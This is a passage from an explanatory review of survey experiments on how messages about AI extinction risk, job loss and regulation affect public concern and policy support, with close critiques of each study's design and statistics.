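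3. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, or about 0.29 points.
4. The interval therefore runs from about −0.18 to 0.40.

The ends of this interval are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures. Study 3 is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth of a point in the perceived impact of immediate risks to a rise of about two-fifths. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is well outside the interval. The same calculation for perceived likelihood in Study 3 gives an interval of about −0.18 to 0.32.

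Whether this refutes the distraction hypothesis depends on how large a fall would matter. Study 3 is good evidence against a fall of half a point, which would be a problem for anyone campaigning against biased software. A fall of a tenth of a point could easily have gone undetected, and might matter if millions of people read such headlines every week. Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible usually choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter to them, then check whether the whole interval is below it. The article's text describes no such test.

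The estimates for impact in Studies 2 and 3 are also 0.53 points apart. By the same kind of calculation, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred pairs of studies. Using only the later, larger study would discard evidence, but averaging the two hides the disagreement. The simple average is a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.05.

Two differences in design could explain the gap. Half of Study 2's participants were British, while all of Study 3's were American. Participants in Study 2 also rated only one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated all the statements in random order. As a result, Study 3's control group, which had read no headlines, still considered a series of existential risks while answering. If thinking about extinction makes other harms look smaller, it could have done so in the control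 group too, and the comparison would then miss part of the effect. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, if either is.

Hoes and Gilardi claim in their title that existential-risk narratives "do not distract", which is stronger than their results justify. In the article itself, they write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes likewise said in the university's release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. These more careful claims seem about right for people who have just read a handful of headlines.

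### A few headlines, read once

The experiments tested milder messages than the public encountered. ChatGPT wrote the headlines in the style of the New York Times, so they were probably calm in tone, and a more emotional warning could have a different effect. The 2023 statement also drew much of its force from the people who signed it. Participants saw the headlines only once, and the article describes no follow-up to test whether the effects lasted. Prolific's volunteers may also have read a lot about AI already, in which case five more headlines would have had less effect.

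Another problem is that the control group read nothing, so the comparison combines the effect of reading about extinction with the effect of reading any news about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, instead used a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI as its baseline, because the article concerned AI but avoided existential risk.

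A control group that reads no headlines is especially poorly suited to testing distraction. Newspaper space is limited, so a story about extinction may take the place of one about biased software, but in the experiments the existential-risk headlines replaced nothing. Comparing people who read about existential risks with people who read about immediate ones comes closest to the newspaper's choice. Hoes and Gilardi plot both groups' average ratings in Study 3, but the article's text doesn't report a direct test of the difference between them.

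Rating scales have a similar weakness, because a participant can rate every harm nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi also used some measures that are closer to a choice, including how people ranked the harms and how important they considered other societal issues. The article reports that immediate harms remained people's top priorities even after they read about existential threats, but it gives no figures for the rankings.

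The experiments could easily have detected a large distraction effect, because concern about immediate harms was already high and had plenty of room to fall. An increase would have been harder to detect, since people near the top of a scale cannot move up much.

Hoes and Gilardi designed Study 3 partly to repeat their first two studies, and it is the best evidence on whether the findings replicate. It again found a rise in existential concern, but not the fall in perceived impact. A replication by another team would be stronger evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still describes the distraction question as contested, and the only experiment it cites on that question is Hoes and Gilardi's.

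### Distracted readers and distracted institutions

Some critics worried more about institutions than about readers. The 2026 review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, makes a related argument about AI companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril compares them with the tobacco firms that responded to the threat of regulation by calling for more research, and argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks.

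An experiment on individual readers cannot settle these claims. Every reader could remain just as concerned about bias while a ministry moved its staff to work on catastrophic risks. A government could also set up an AI office because of extinction risk and then use it to deal with fraud. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individual readers, but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

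The institutional version of the distraction argument needs separate evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the common argument that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distracts from present harms. For this to be right, hype and investment must have increased, the talk must have caused the increase, and the increase must have drawn effort away from present harms. The second claim is doubtful because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm. The third is doubtful because companies with more money at stake may pay more attention to immediate harms that could damage their brands.

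The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had once made the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction among individuals from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

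### From concern to policy support

Concern about AI matters to a campaign mainly if it leads people to support a policy or take action. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people supported and signed a petition on responsible AI development, and in Study 2 they also measured support for AI governance and policies. These outcomes would be better evidence of persuasion than the capability ratings, but the article's text lists them without giving results. The data and code are in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so others can check whether the existential-risk headlines led to more signatures than the immediate-risk ones.

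A 2025 media-framing experiment in the journal Science Communication did report effects on policy views, though it did not test an extinction message by itself. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, and another read a 405-word article about its risks. Both articles covered everyday subjects such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. For example, the benefits article promised personalized learning, while the risks article warned that students might stop learning to write.

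The answers were on seven-point scales, and the table compares each article with the definition alone.

| What people rated | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life (higher = more positive) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant fall | +0.21 |
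| Agreement that scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No significant effect | +0.31 |

The risks article had larger effects than the benefits article on every measure. It made beliefs about AI's effects more negative by 0.80 points but raised support for regulation by only 0.21 points, perhaps partly because many participants already favored regulation. It also reduced trust in science to solve problems by 0.22 points, a side effect that campaigners may not want.

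Comparisons with the control group call for caution because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The article groups therefore contain only the more patient readers, while the control group also includes impatient people. The final article groups had 829 and 877 people, compared with 1,330 in the control group. If the three groups started out equal in size, many people are missing from the article groups, and the comparison with the control group is no longer fully random. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer because the same rule applied to both. Their readers ended up 1.2 points apart on AI's effects. Another reason for caution is that the effects on the balance of benefits and risks and on support for development are identical, down to their P values, which may be a coincidence or a copying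 error.

Each article combined several arguments, so it is unclear which of them changed people's minds. An earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021) used a single sentence, sometimes with pictures. The negative version said that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read neither version and 59 percent of those who read the positive one.

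The warning about everyday harms may have had larger effects than the warning about extinction partly because it was more detailed. It was an article of about 400 words, while the extinction warning was a sentence, and the researchers who ran the newer experiment thought the extra detail was a likely reason for its larger effects. Timing may also matter. Choi (2023) found that people perceived greater risks when a message placed AI's impacts in the near future instead of the distant future. Extinction headlines usually describe a later danger than headlines about biased software, so even a well-matched comparison of the two may partly measure how soon readers expect the harm.

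## Experiments on how the extinction case is argued

Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger that people read about. Four other studies tested ways of arguing the extinction case, such as using a video or an article, choosing a particular argument, or making the message more or less frightening. In the main results of each, people rated the risk higher on average after hearing the case. The average estimate rose by only 1.3 percentage points in one study and by nearly 7 in another, and differences in study design may explain part of that gap.

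### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, ran the earliest study in December 2022. Otto (2023) reported the results in *Paper Summary*, 13 days before the pause letter. At the start of the study, the Observatory asked participants an open question about what might end humanity. Only about 7 percent of the Americans and 11 percent of the Dutch mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities.

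The Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific for ten surveys of 50 people. Participants in each survey read a news article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Before and after, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

No comparison group watched a video about something else, so repetition or demand effects may account for some of the 6.8 points.

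The Observatory also asked people to rank the events that could cause extinction, and counted their awareness as raised if AI newly appeared on their list or moved up it. On average, 40 percent of participants met this criterion, with results for single items ranging from 26 to 64 percent. This measure is harder to trust because someone who has just watched a video about AI will probably think of AI when listing dangers, whether or not the video was convincing. The scoring of the percentage estimates was also lopsided, because it counted a person whose estimate fell as showing no effect.

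Videos raised awareness more than articles did, by an average of 4.8 points, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. But the videos and articles also differed in content, speakers and length. A CNN clip did especially well, which one reader of the Observatory's summary attributed to Stephen Hawking's reputation and another to the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also appears in it. Showing some people a video and giving others its transcript would be a better test of the medium.

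In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. This time it also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The figures for stated probability are approximate.

| Item | Rise in average stated probability | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time, essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 |
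| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 |
| The Economist | 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | 8 points | 0.7 |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | 4 points | 0.9 |

The researchers concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55 to 62 percent for Fox News. The results for concern fit this explanation, but those for probability don't fit it well, because Time published both the item with the largest rise and one of the two with the smallest. The outlet's reputation can't explain that difference.

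The two Fox News items also complicate the earlier result about video, because the Fox News video raised people's stated probability about twice as much as the article did but raised their concern slightly less. With 50 people per item, a few large changes can shift an average. The median rose least for the CNN item, both Fox News items and the article by Barten and Yampolskiy, which suggests that a minority of participants accounted for much of the rise in the CNN and Fox News averages.

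### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young tested different arguments that AI threatens humanity, all in the same medium. They had written up ten and wanted to know whether the ones they found weak would also fail with the public. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one, and call the result a "small and scrappy poll". Grace published their account in September 2024 as AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

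Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

An eleventh argument was a placebo. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute substantially to music production. If people raised their estimates after reading it, the case for extinction could not be the reason.

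In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. Across the ten genuine arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points from a starting average of 24 percent. The starting median was 11 percent.

Of 500 people, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If the arguments had no effect and everyone who changed their answer was equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates. Under the Observatory's scoring, 20 percent of people would count as having become more aware, and the 15 percent who moved down would be included in the "no effect" group.

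The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes going wrong: people using much greater power for bad ends, AI making catastrophic tools available, and change coming too fast to control. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, came next. Arguments about black boxes (powerful systems whose workings nobody understands), large impacts and the interaction of many AI systems did worse, and the argument from expert opinion did worst.

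The success of the "catastrophic tools" argument is consistent with the polls in which people worried more about misuse than about extinction. The argument presents misuse as a way humanity could end, so a campaigner could use it while keeping the extinction frame. But only about 45 people read each argument and the average change was small, so a repeat of the study could easily produce a different ranking of the arguments.

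Only two arguments, both genuine, did worse than the music argument at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from noise. A more charitable explanation is that people were rating whether the argument was sound, and it is quite plausible that AI will contribute a lot to music. If so, they understood the text, but their ratings are weak evidence of whether it made them more worried.

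### Asking people whether they changed their minds

A small study by Noah Wilson seems to contradict AI Impacts. Of Wilson's 100 participants, 79 percent became more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. One text reported expert views, another explained how an AI might take its goals too literally, a third compared superintelligence with a familiar human situation, and the last told a story about humans gradually losing control.

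The main difference was that AI Impacts asked for a probability twice and compared the answers, while Wilson asked people after the reading how it had affected their concern. People who have just read a warning can easily say they are somewhat more concerned without changing their estimate of the risk, especially if the other answer sounds callous. The first 20 participants were also Wilson's friends and family.

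The loss-of-control story had the highest average and the text about literal goals the lowest, but the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant. Wilson also reports an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 for concern and calls it a moderate impact of the readings. Here, Cohen's f measures how much average responses differed among the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed people. With 100 people and four equally effective texts, chance alone would typically produce a value of around 0.18, close to the 0.176 Wilson reports for support for regulation.

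### How an expert estimate of 5 percent can reassure people

Grace found the poor result for expert opinion interesting because people so often cite experts when they argue publicly that the risk is real. The text told readers that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. That figure matches AI Impacts' own surveys of AI researchers. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, and the median answer to questions about extinction or similar outcomes was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

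A reader who commented on the AI Impacts post pointed out the likely problem, which is that most participants had started above 5 percent. Suppose readers treat the experts as somewhat better informed and move one-fifth of the way toward their figure:

New estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × 5 percent

Someone who started at 1 percent rises to 1.8 percent, and someone who started at 50 percent falls to 41 percent. A group's average falls from 24 percent to 20.2 percent, so the campaigner's preferred measure goes down even though every reader believed the experts.

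The effect also depends on whether the text cites the median or the mean. According to Kestin and Soares, researchers' answers to one version of the extinction question had a median of 5 percent but a mean of 16.2 percent, because some answers were very high. If the text had cited the mean, the same rule would have raised the estimate of a person at the public's median from 11 percent to about 12. The group average would still have fallen, but only by about 1.6 points.

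The reader who noticed the problem also suspected that people name higher figures than they believe, since the world would look different if an ordinary person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. If so, people who see the expert figure may be correcting an answer they hadn't thought about much.

This result is a reason for caution about quoting a number, but it is not strong evidence against citing experts. The Center for AI Safety's statement named well-known signatories and gave no percentage, so readers had no lower figure to move toward. The effect also depends on the audience's initial estimate, since people who put the risk near zero should find 5 percent alarming.

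### When readers also see the counterarguments

In AI Impacts' first round, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate of the risk after reading an argument that AI was dangerous, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. One participant in the surveys rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut the estimate from 26 percent to zero.

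Grace and Young now think the cause was the counterarguments they had printed under each argument. When they removed these in two later rounds, estimates rose overall. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 21 to seven in only about one group in 80. But each round had different participants, who weren't randomly assigned to see the counterarguments or not, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

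If Grace and Young are right, a few objections can more than cancel an argument's effect. This would be a serious problem for campaigners, because their opponents can reply outside a survey. A commenter on the post found the reversal embarrassing for humans and proposed adding a response to each counterargument. Those responses might simply reverse the effect again, but they might also help readers understand the argument better.

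### Boxes, sliders and buttons

AI Impacts also varied how people entered their estimates. Some typed a number, some used a slider and others clicked a button with a range, such as 5 to 25 percent. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Young's explanation is that having buttons for less than 1 percent and for 1 to 5 percent made low answers seem more normal.

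The format also affected how many people seemed to change their minds. Answers moved more in both directions with a slider, probably because it is hard to land on the same number twice. Someone who went from 24 to 26 percent may have been trying to repeat the first answer. Buttons hide small changes because a single button covers every answer between 5 and 25 percent.

How the question is asked can have a much larger effect. AI Impacts' FAQ describes work by Karger and colleagues (2023), who gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates for human extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual method. With a difference that large, a person who would have said 5 percent might say 1 in 15 million.

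In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the research, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Grace is less worried, arguing that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would naturally round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. She also knows of only one study that has found the effect, and doubts that the lower answers are more accurate. The examples may have pulled people toward tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale pulls them toward larger ones.

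The format of a probability also affects how people perceive the risk in a message. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20", although the two are equal. The "1 in X" format has the opposite effect when people are asked to estimate a risk themselves. They then give lower estimates, at least when the question includes examples of rare events.

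The averages from these studies, including the 24 percent, therefore don't establish a settled public forecast. A change from before to after is more informative because people answer in the same format both times. Its size still depends on that format, so a 2-point rise on a slider is not quite the same result as a 2-point rise calculated from buttons.

### Fear, hope and belief that regulation works

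Johanna Roniger tested the effect of tone for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the risks, another was hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

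Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Nine percent of those who read the fearful article chose the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If each group had about 300 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for this 7 percentage point difference is about 3 to 11. The fearful article also cut the share who chose the lowest rating to a third of the control group's.

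For policy, Roniger reports which articles had an effect but gives no effect sizes in her published summary.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fearful article highest, then mixed, then hopeful |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | All three articles above the control group, with no significant difference among them |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fearful article had the strongest effect |
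| Intention to read about or discuss AI risk | Fearful and hopeful articles above the control group, with small effects |

Average support for a regulator was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The result still shows that one message can raise perceived risk less than another without clearly producing less support for regulation.

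Roniger's explanation is that support for a regulator depends partly on whether people think regulation would work. The more effective they thought it would be, the more they supported it. This could offset a difference in fear. Suppose a frightening article leads a reader to put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, but the reader thinks regulation would prevent only a tenth of such catastrophes. In the reader's view, regulation would then remove 2 percentage points of risk. If a hopeful article led the same reader to say 12 percent, but also that regulation would prevent half of them, it would remove 6 points.

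Readers found the fearful article less credible, which offset some of its effect on perceived risk. Fear was still associated with more support for a regulator, so the loss of credibility isn't enough reason to avoid frightening people. A campaigner who wants a regulator should probably also explain what it would do and why that would help.

Support for a pause seems to follow a different pattern. People who felt more afraid supported it more, while those who felt more hopeful supported it less. This may be because readers who hear that safety work is going well see less reason to stop development. A message that wins support for one policy could therefore work poorly for another.

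These explanations are less certain than the comparisons among the articles. Roniger assigned the articles at random, but an experimenter can't directly assign fear or a belief in regulation. People who already favored regulation may have said it would work because they favored it. An experiment could test the explanation by giving everyone the same warning and also showing a random half evidence that regulation has made another technology safer.

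The study also used only one article for each tone. As a reader of Roniger's post noted, the articles may have differed in other ways that affected the results. Roniger herself urges caution because this was her first study of the kind, she had one summer to write it, and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

People who read the fearful article in Roniger's experiment were more likely to say they would look for information about AI risk and start a conversation about it. This counts against the worry, raised by Trippenbach and colleagues, that people avoid reminders of death. But it is easy to state such intentions in a survey, and Roniger did not check whether anyone followed through.

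### An evening at Harvard

The audience at the Harvard book talk heard a much longer version of the case. Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and others, such as that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. Soares could answer each one, as the AI Impacts commenter had wanted.

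The average estimate of the 89 people who completed both surveys rose by 6.4 points, but the direction and size of the change depended on how much they said they had already known about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
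| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. Kestin and Soares conclude that such events are most likely to change the views of newcomers. This is plausible, because someone who has already read the arguments has less to learn from hearing them again.

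But the researchers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so how much people learned there could have affected which group they put themselves in. Someone who had just heard an hour of unfamiliar arguments might decide that they had known only "a little" before, and someone who heard nothing surprising might choose "a great deal". Asking beforehand would have avoided this.

The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence weak. The ten called themselves experts on the arguments and were not necessarily AI researchers. The result is not good evidence that knowledge makes people less worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

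The answer format exaggerates some changes and hides others. People chose among seven ranges, and the researchers used each range's midpoint to calculate the average. A change from 59 to 61 percent would count as a rise from 50 to 70, while a change from 41 to 59 would not count at all. This is also why the median could jump from 50 to 70 percent even though most people gave the same answer twice.

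Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement was already high and rose from 93 to 96 percent, while strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this increase in confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. It may be, but an eloquent speaker can make an audience more confident even if the speaker is wrong.

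The researchers report that their data are 3,734 times more likely under the hypothesis that best fits them than if people had been equally likely to move up or down. This figure only addresses whether 29 rises and six falls could be a coincidence, not whether the argument, the social pressure in the room or the repeated question caused the rises. Soares was also assessing the effect of his own talk.

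The audience was self-selected, and only 89 people completed both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and 24 only the second. If those who left early found the talk unconvincing, the results from the 89 would make it look more persuasive than it was.

### What randomization supports

Of the four main studies, Roniger's gives the firmest evidence that the message changed readers' views, because she assigned the articles at random and had a control group. Her results indicate that a single article about AI catastrophe can raise both perceived risk and support for a regulator, at least immediately afterward, and that a fearful article raises perceived risk more than a hopeful one.

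AI Impacts' results are useful mainly as a caution against overestimating how well arguments persuade. Two of the ten genuine arguments did no better than a sham argument, a paragraph about music, so some of the change in people's answers after any argument is probably noise. Researchers who didn't include a sham argument would count that change as persuasion. The comparison is fair if people were assigned to arguments by chance, but the post doesn't explain how they were assigned.

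The Observatory and Harvard studies found average rises of 6.8 and 6.4 points, about five times the rise in AI Impacts' main round. Longer and more vivid messages could explain the gap, since a news video or an hour of discussion contains much more than a short argument. So could pressure to give the expected answer, which would be stronger in a lecture hall than on a website. The pre-post studies can't separate these explanations, but they suggest that newcomers, videos and trusted outlets are worth testing further.

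Organizers could test a talk's effect cheaply when more people register than the room can hold. They could draw lots for the seats and survey both the winners and the losers a week later. Both groups would have wanted to come, and any difference between their estimates of the risk would be an effect of attending that had lasted at least a week.

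## Experiments on job-loss and national-security messages

Job loss and national security are two obvious alternatives for campaigners who drop the extinction frame. Researchers have tested warnings about job loss in a large recent experiment. The main experiment on national security dates from before ChatGPT.

### A politician's warning about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The experiment ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, the day before the American presidential election. The paper is a discussion paper and has not been peer reviewed.

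Participants read either no speech or one of three short speeches by an invented politician. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicts that automation and AI will bring fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, and promises to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicts higher productivity and new jobs, and promises to promote the technology. In the balanced one, the politician combines both messages and calls the future uncertain. Participants who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, but they could reread it.

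Before reading any speech, about 66 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 24 percent picked the right description of how chatbots work from three options, which is worse than guessing. Among those who read no speech, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45 percent said they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the speeches.

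The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a P value below 0.05.

| Outcome | Pessimistic speech | Balanced speech | Optimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | +6.7* | +4.0* | −2.6* |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | +12.1* | +5.5* | −2.9* |
| Would sign any petition | +0.8 | −3.5* | −3.0* |
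| Would sign the pessimistic petition | +0.9 | −1.4 | −2.3* |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −0.9 | −3.4* | −1.3 |

The warning about jobs increased demand for political action. The increase was 6.3 points in the American sample, 10.8 in Italy and 2.7 in Germany, where it was not significant. Battiston and colleagues describe the results as similar across countries, but judging by their standard errors, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Italy and Germany less than one time in a hundred.

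It is harder to say which beliefs changed. The largest effect was on how often people mentioned job losses in their reasons, but they wrote those reasons just after reading the speech, and some may have repeated it. The researchers asked for forecasts about jobs in general only beforehand. Afterward, they asked people how likely they were to lose their own job to automation or AI within five years, and found no significant differences among the groups. People seem to have wanted action because of what might happen to workers in general, which is a problem for anyone who favors the job-loss frame on the grounds that it feels personal.

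Demand for intervention did not turn into a clear demand for particular policies. People could choose any of nine policies, and all three speeches slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education. The optimistic speech did this about as much as the pessimistic one, so the content of the warning is probably not the reason. But support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

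The comprehension questions may explain part of this odd pattern. Younger, less educated and poorer people were more likely to quit when they reached those questions, which the control group never saw. As in the media-framing experiment that removed hurried readers, the people left in the speech groups may have been more patient, and so more willing to work through a list of policies. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and income did not weaken the main results, but it cannot correct for patience. Readers of the pessimistic and optimistic speeches all faced the same questions and still differed by 9.3 points on intervention, so the content of the speeches mattered there.

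In another experiment, cited by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and others (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation but not for traditional redistribution.

### More demand for action, no more signatures

The claim in the paper's subtitle that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential" applies only to the balanced and optimistic speeches, which made people less willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. This result gives campaigners no reason to fear that warning about job losses will put people off, but little reason to expect it to bring in more signatures.

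About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did so on Change.org. Of those signatures, 52 percent went to the balanced petition, 36 percent to the pessimistic one and 12 percent to the optimistic one. The researchers could not link the signatures to the speeches, so the experiment does not show whether any speech led more people to sign.

The pessimistic speech did affect one group, people over 65, raising their willingness to sign by 6.7 points and their support for the pessimistic petition by 7.7. Most people that age have retired, which again suggests concern for others rather than for their own jobs. But this was one of a dozen or so subgroups, so the result may be due to chance.

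Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found that the groups no longer differed in demand for intervention. With that many people, the follow-up would probably have detected the original effects if they had persisted in full, but it could easily have missed effects half as large. Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, and either event could have made participants forget a short speech.

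### Why the researchers think AI has not divided voters

Battiston and colleagues set out to explain why parties had said so little about AI. AI rarely appeared in party leaders' Facebook posts or the main parties' election programs in the three countries.

Part of their explanation is that the speeches weakened people's existing views rather than hardening them. The pessimistic speech increased concern about job losses mostly among optimists, and the optimistic speech reduced it only among pessimists. This makes the issue of little use to a politician who wants to rally one side against the other. The researchers add that nobody yet knows who will lose most from AI, so it is hard for a party to decide which voters to court. They also note that the pessimistic speech brought no particular gain in support for the usual center-left and center-right remedies.

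This argument is only partly convincing. Winning over people who disagree normally helps a politician, and the pessimistic speech did so without measurably reducing signatures. The argument's stronger point is that the speech created no enthusiasm, which a party needs if voters are to associate it with an issue.

The researchers also say that the speeches reduced polarization, by which they mean people choosing extreme petitions over moderate ones. After the balanced or optimistic speech, a larger share of those willing to sign chose the balanced petition. The closest evidence on a gap between political parties is that the speeches' effects did not differ significantly between people who placed themselves on the left, in the center and on the right. That analysis combines three countries, so it could miss a split between Republicans and Democrats.

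A more basic limit is that the invented politician belonged to no party. Voters often adopt their party's view of an unfamiliar issue, so a job-loss warning from a Democratic candidate might persuade Democrats and irritate Republicans, even if both respond in the same way to a politician with no party. The experiment shows that the argument did not divide people in late 2024, but it did not test how they would respond if party leaders made it.

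### Beliefs that already follow party lines

Borwein, Magistro and three co-authors reach a gloomier conclusion in a study for *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about AI's economic effects were already "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines", according to the abstract of a preprint, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. In July 2026, Dolan reported that politicians could easily exploit these divisions (*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

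*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) uses answers that YouGov collected in November 2023, almost a year before Battiston and colleagues began their study. It is therefore not evidence that AI became more partisan between the two studies.

The researchers asked survey respondents whether AI would replace workers or complement them, and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. If many of those who expect AI to replace workers also expect lower wages and less hiring, the method would put them in one class, even if they differ in age and income. The method estimates the probability that each person belongs to each class, and researchers have to decide how many classes describe the data best, so the classes are a useful summary rather than fixed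 types of people.

The team settled on four groups. "Complementers" see AI as a tool that helps workers, "Substituters" expect it to replace them, and "Uncertains" are undecided. Magistro describes the fourth group, "Skeptics", as doubtful of AI's promised impacts, but *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of the grant for her next project, describes them as people without decisive views.

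Substituters tend to favor automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers prefer to help workers adapt, such as through retraining or wage insurance, which replaces part of the income people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. In American politics, mainly Republicans support immigration limits and mainly Democrats support heavier regulation of business. Candidates of either party could therefore appeal to a fear of replacement, and these policy preferences may follow existing party lines less closely than the abstract suggests.

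These results conflict less with those of Battiston and colleagues than they seem to. If 50 percent of one party and 35 percent of the other think AI will replace workers, and a speech adds 7 points to both, the gap between the parties stays at 15 points. Borwein and her co-authors measured the kind of gap that exists before the speech, whereas Battiston and colleagues measured the speech's effect.

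A survey alone cannot show that politicians can easily exploit the gap. That requires evidence that a politician's message wins votes or drives the parties apart. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Borwein's own team that suggests otherwise. It found that messages about protecting workers were less effective when they concerned automation and AI than when they concerned immigration or offshoring. One reason may be that voters can more easily blame a foreign competitor than a machine.

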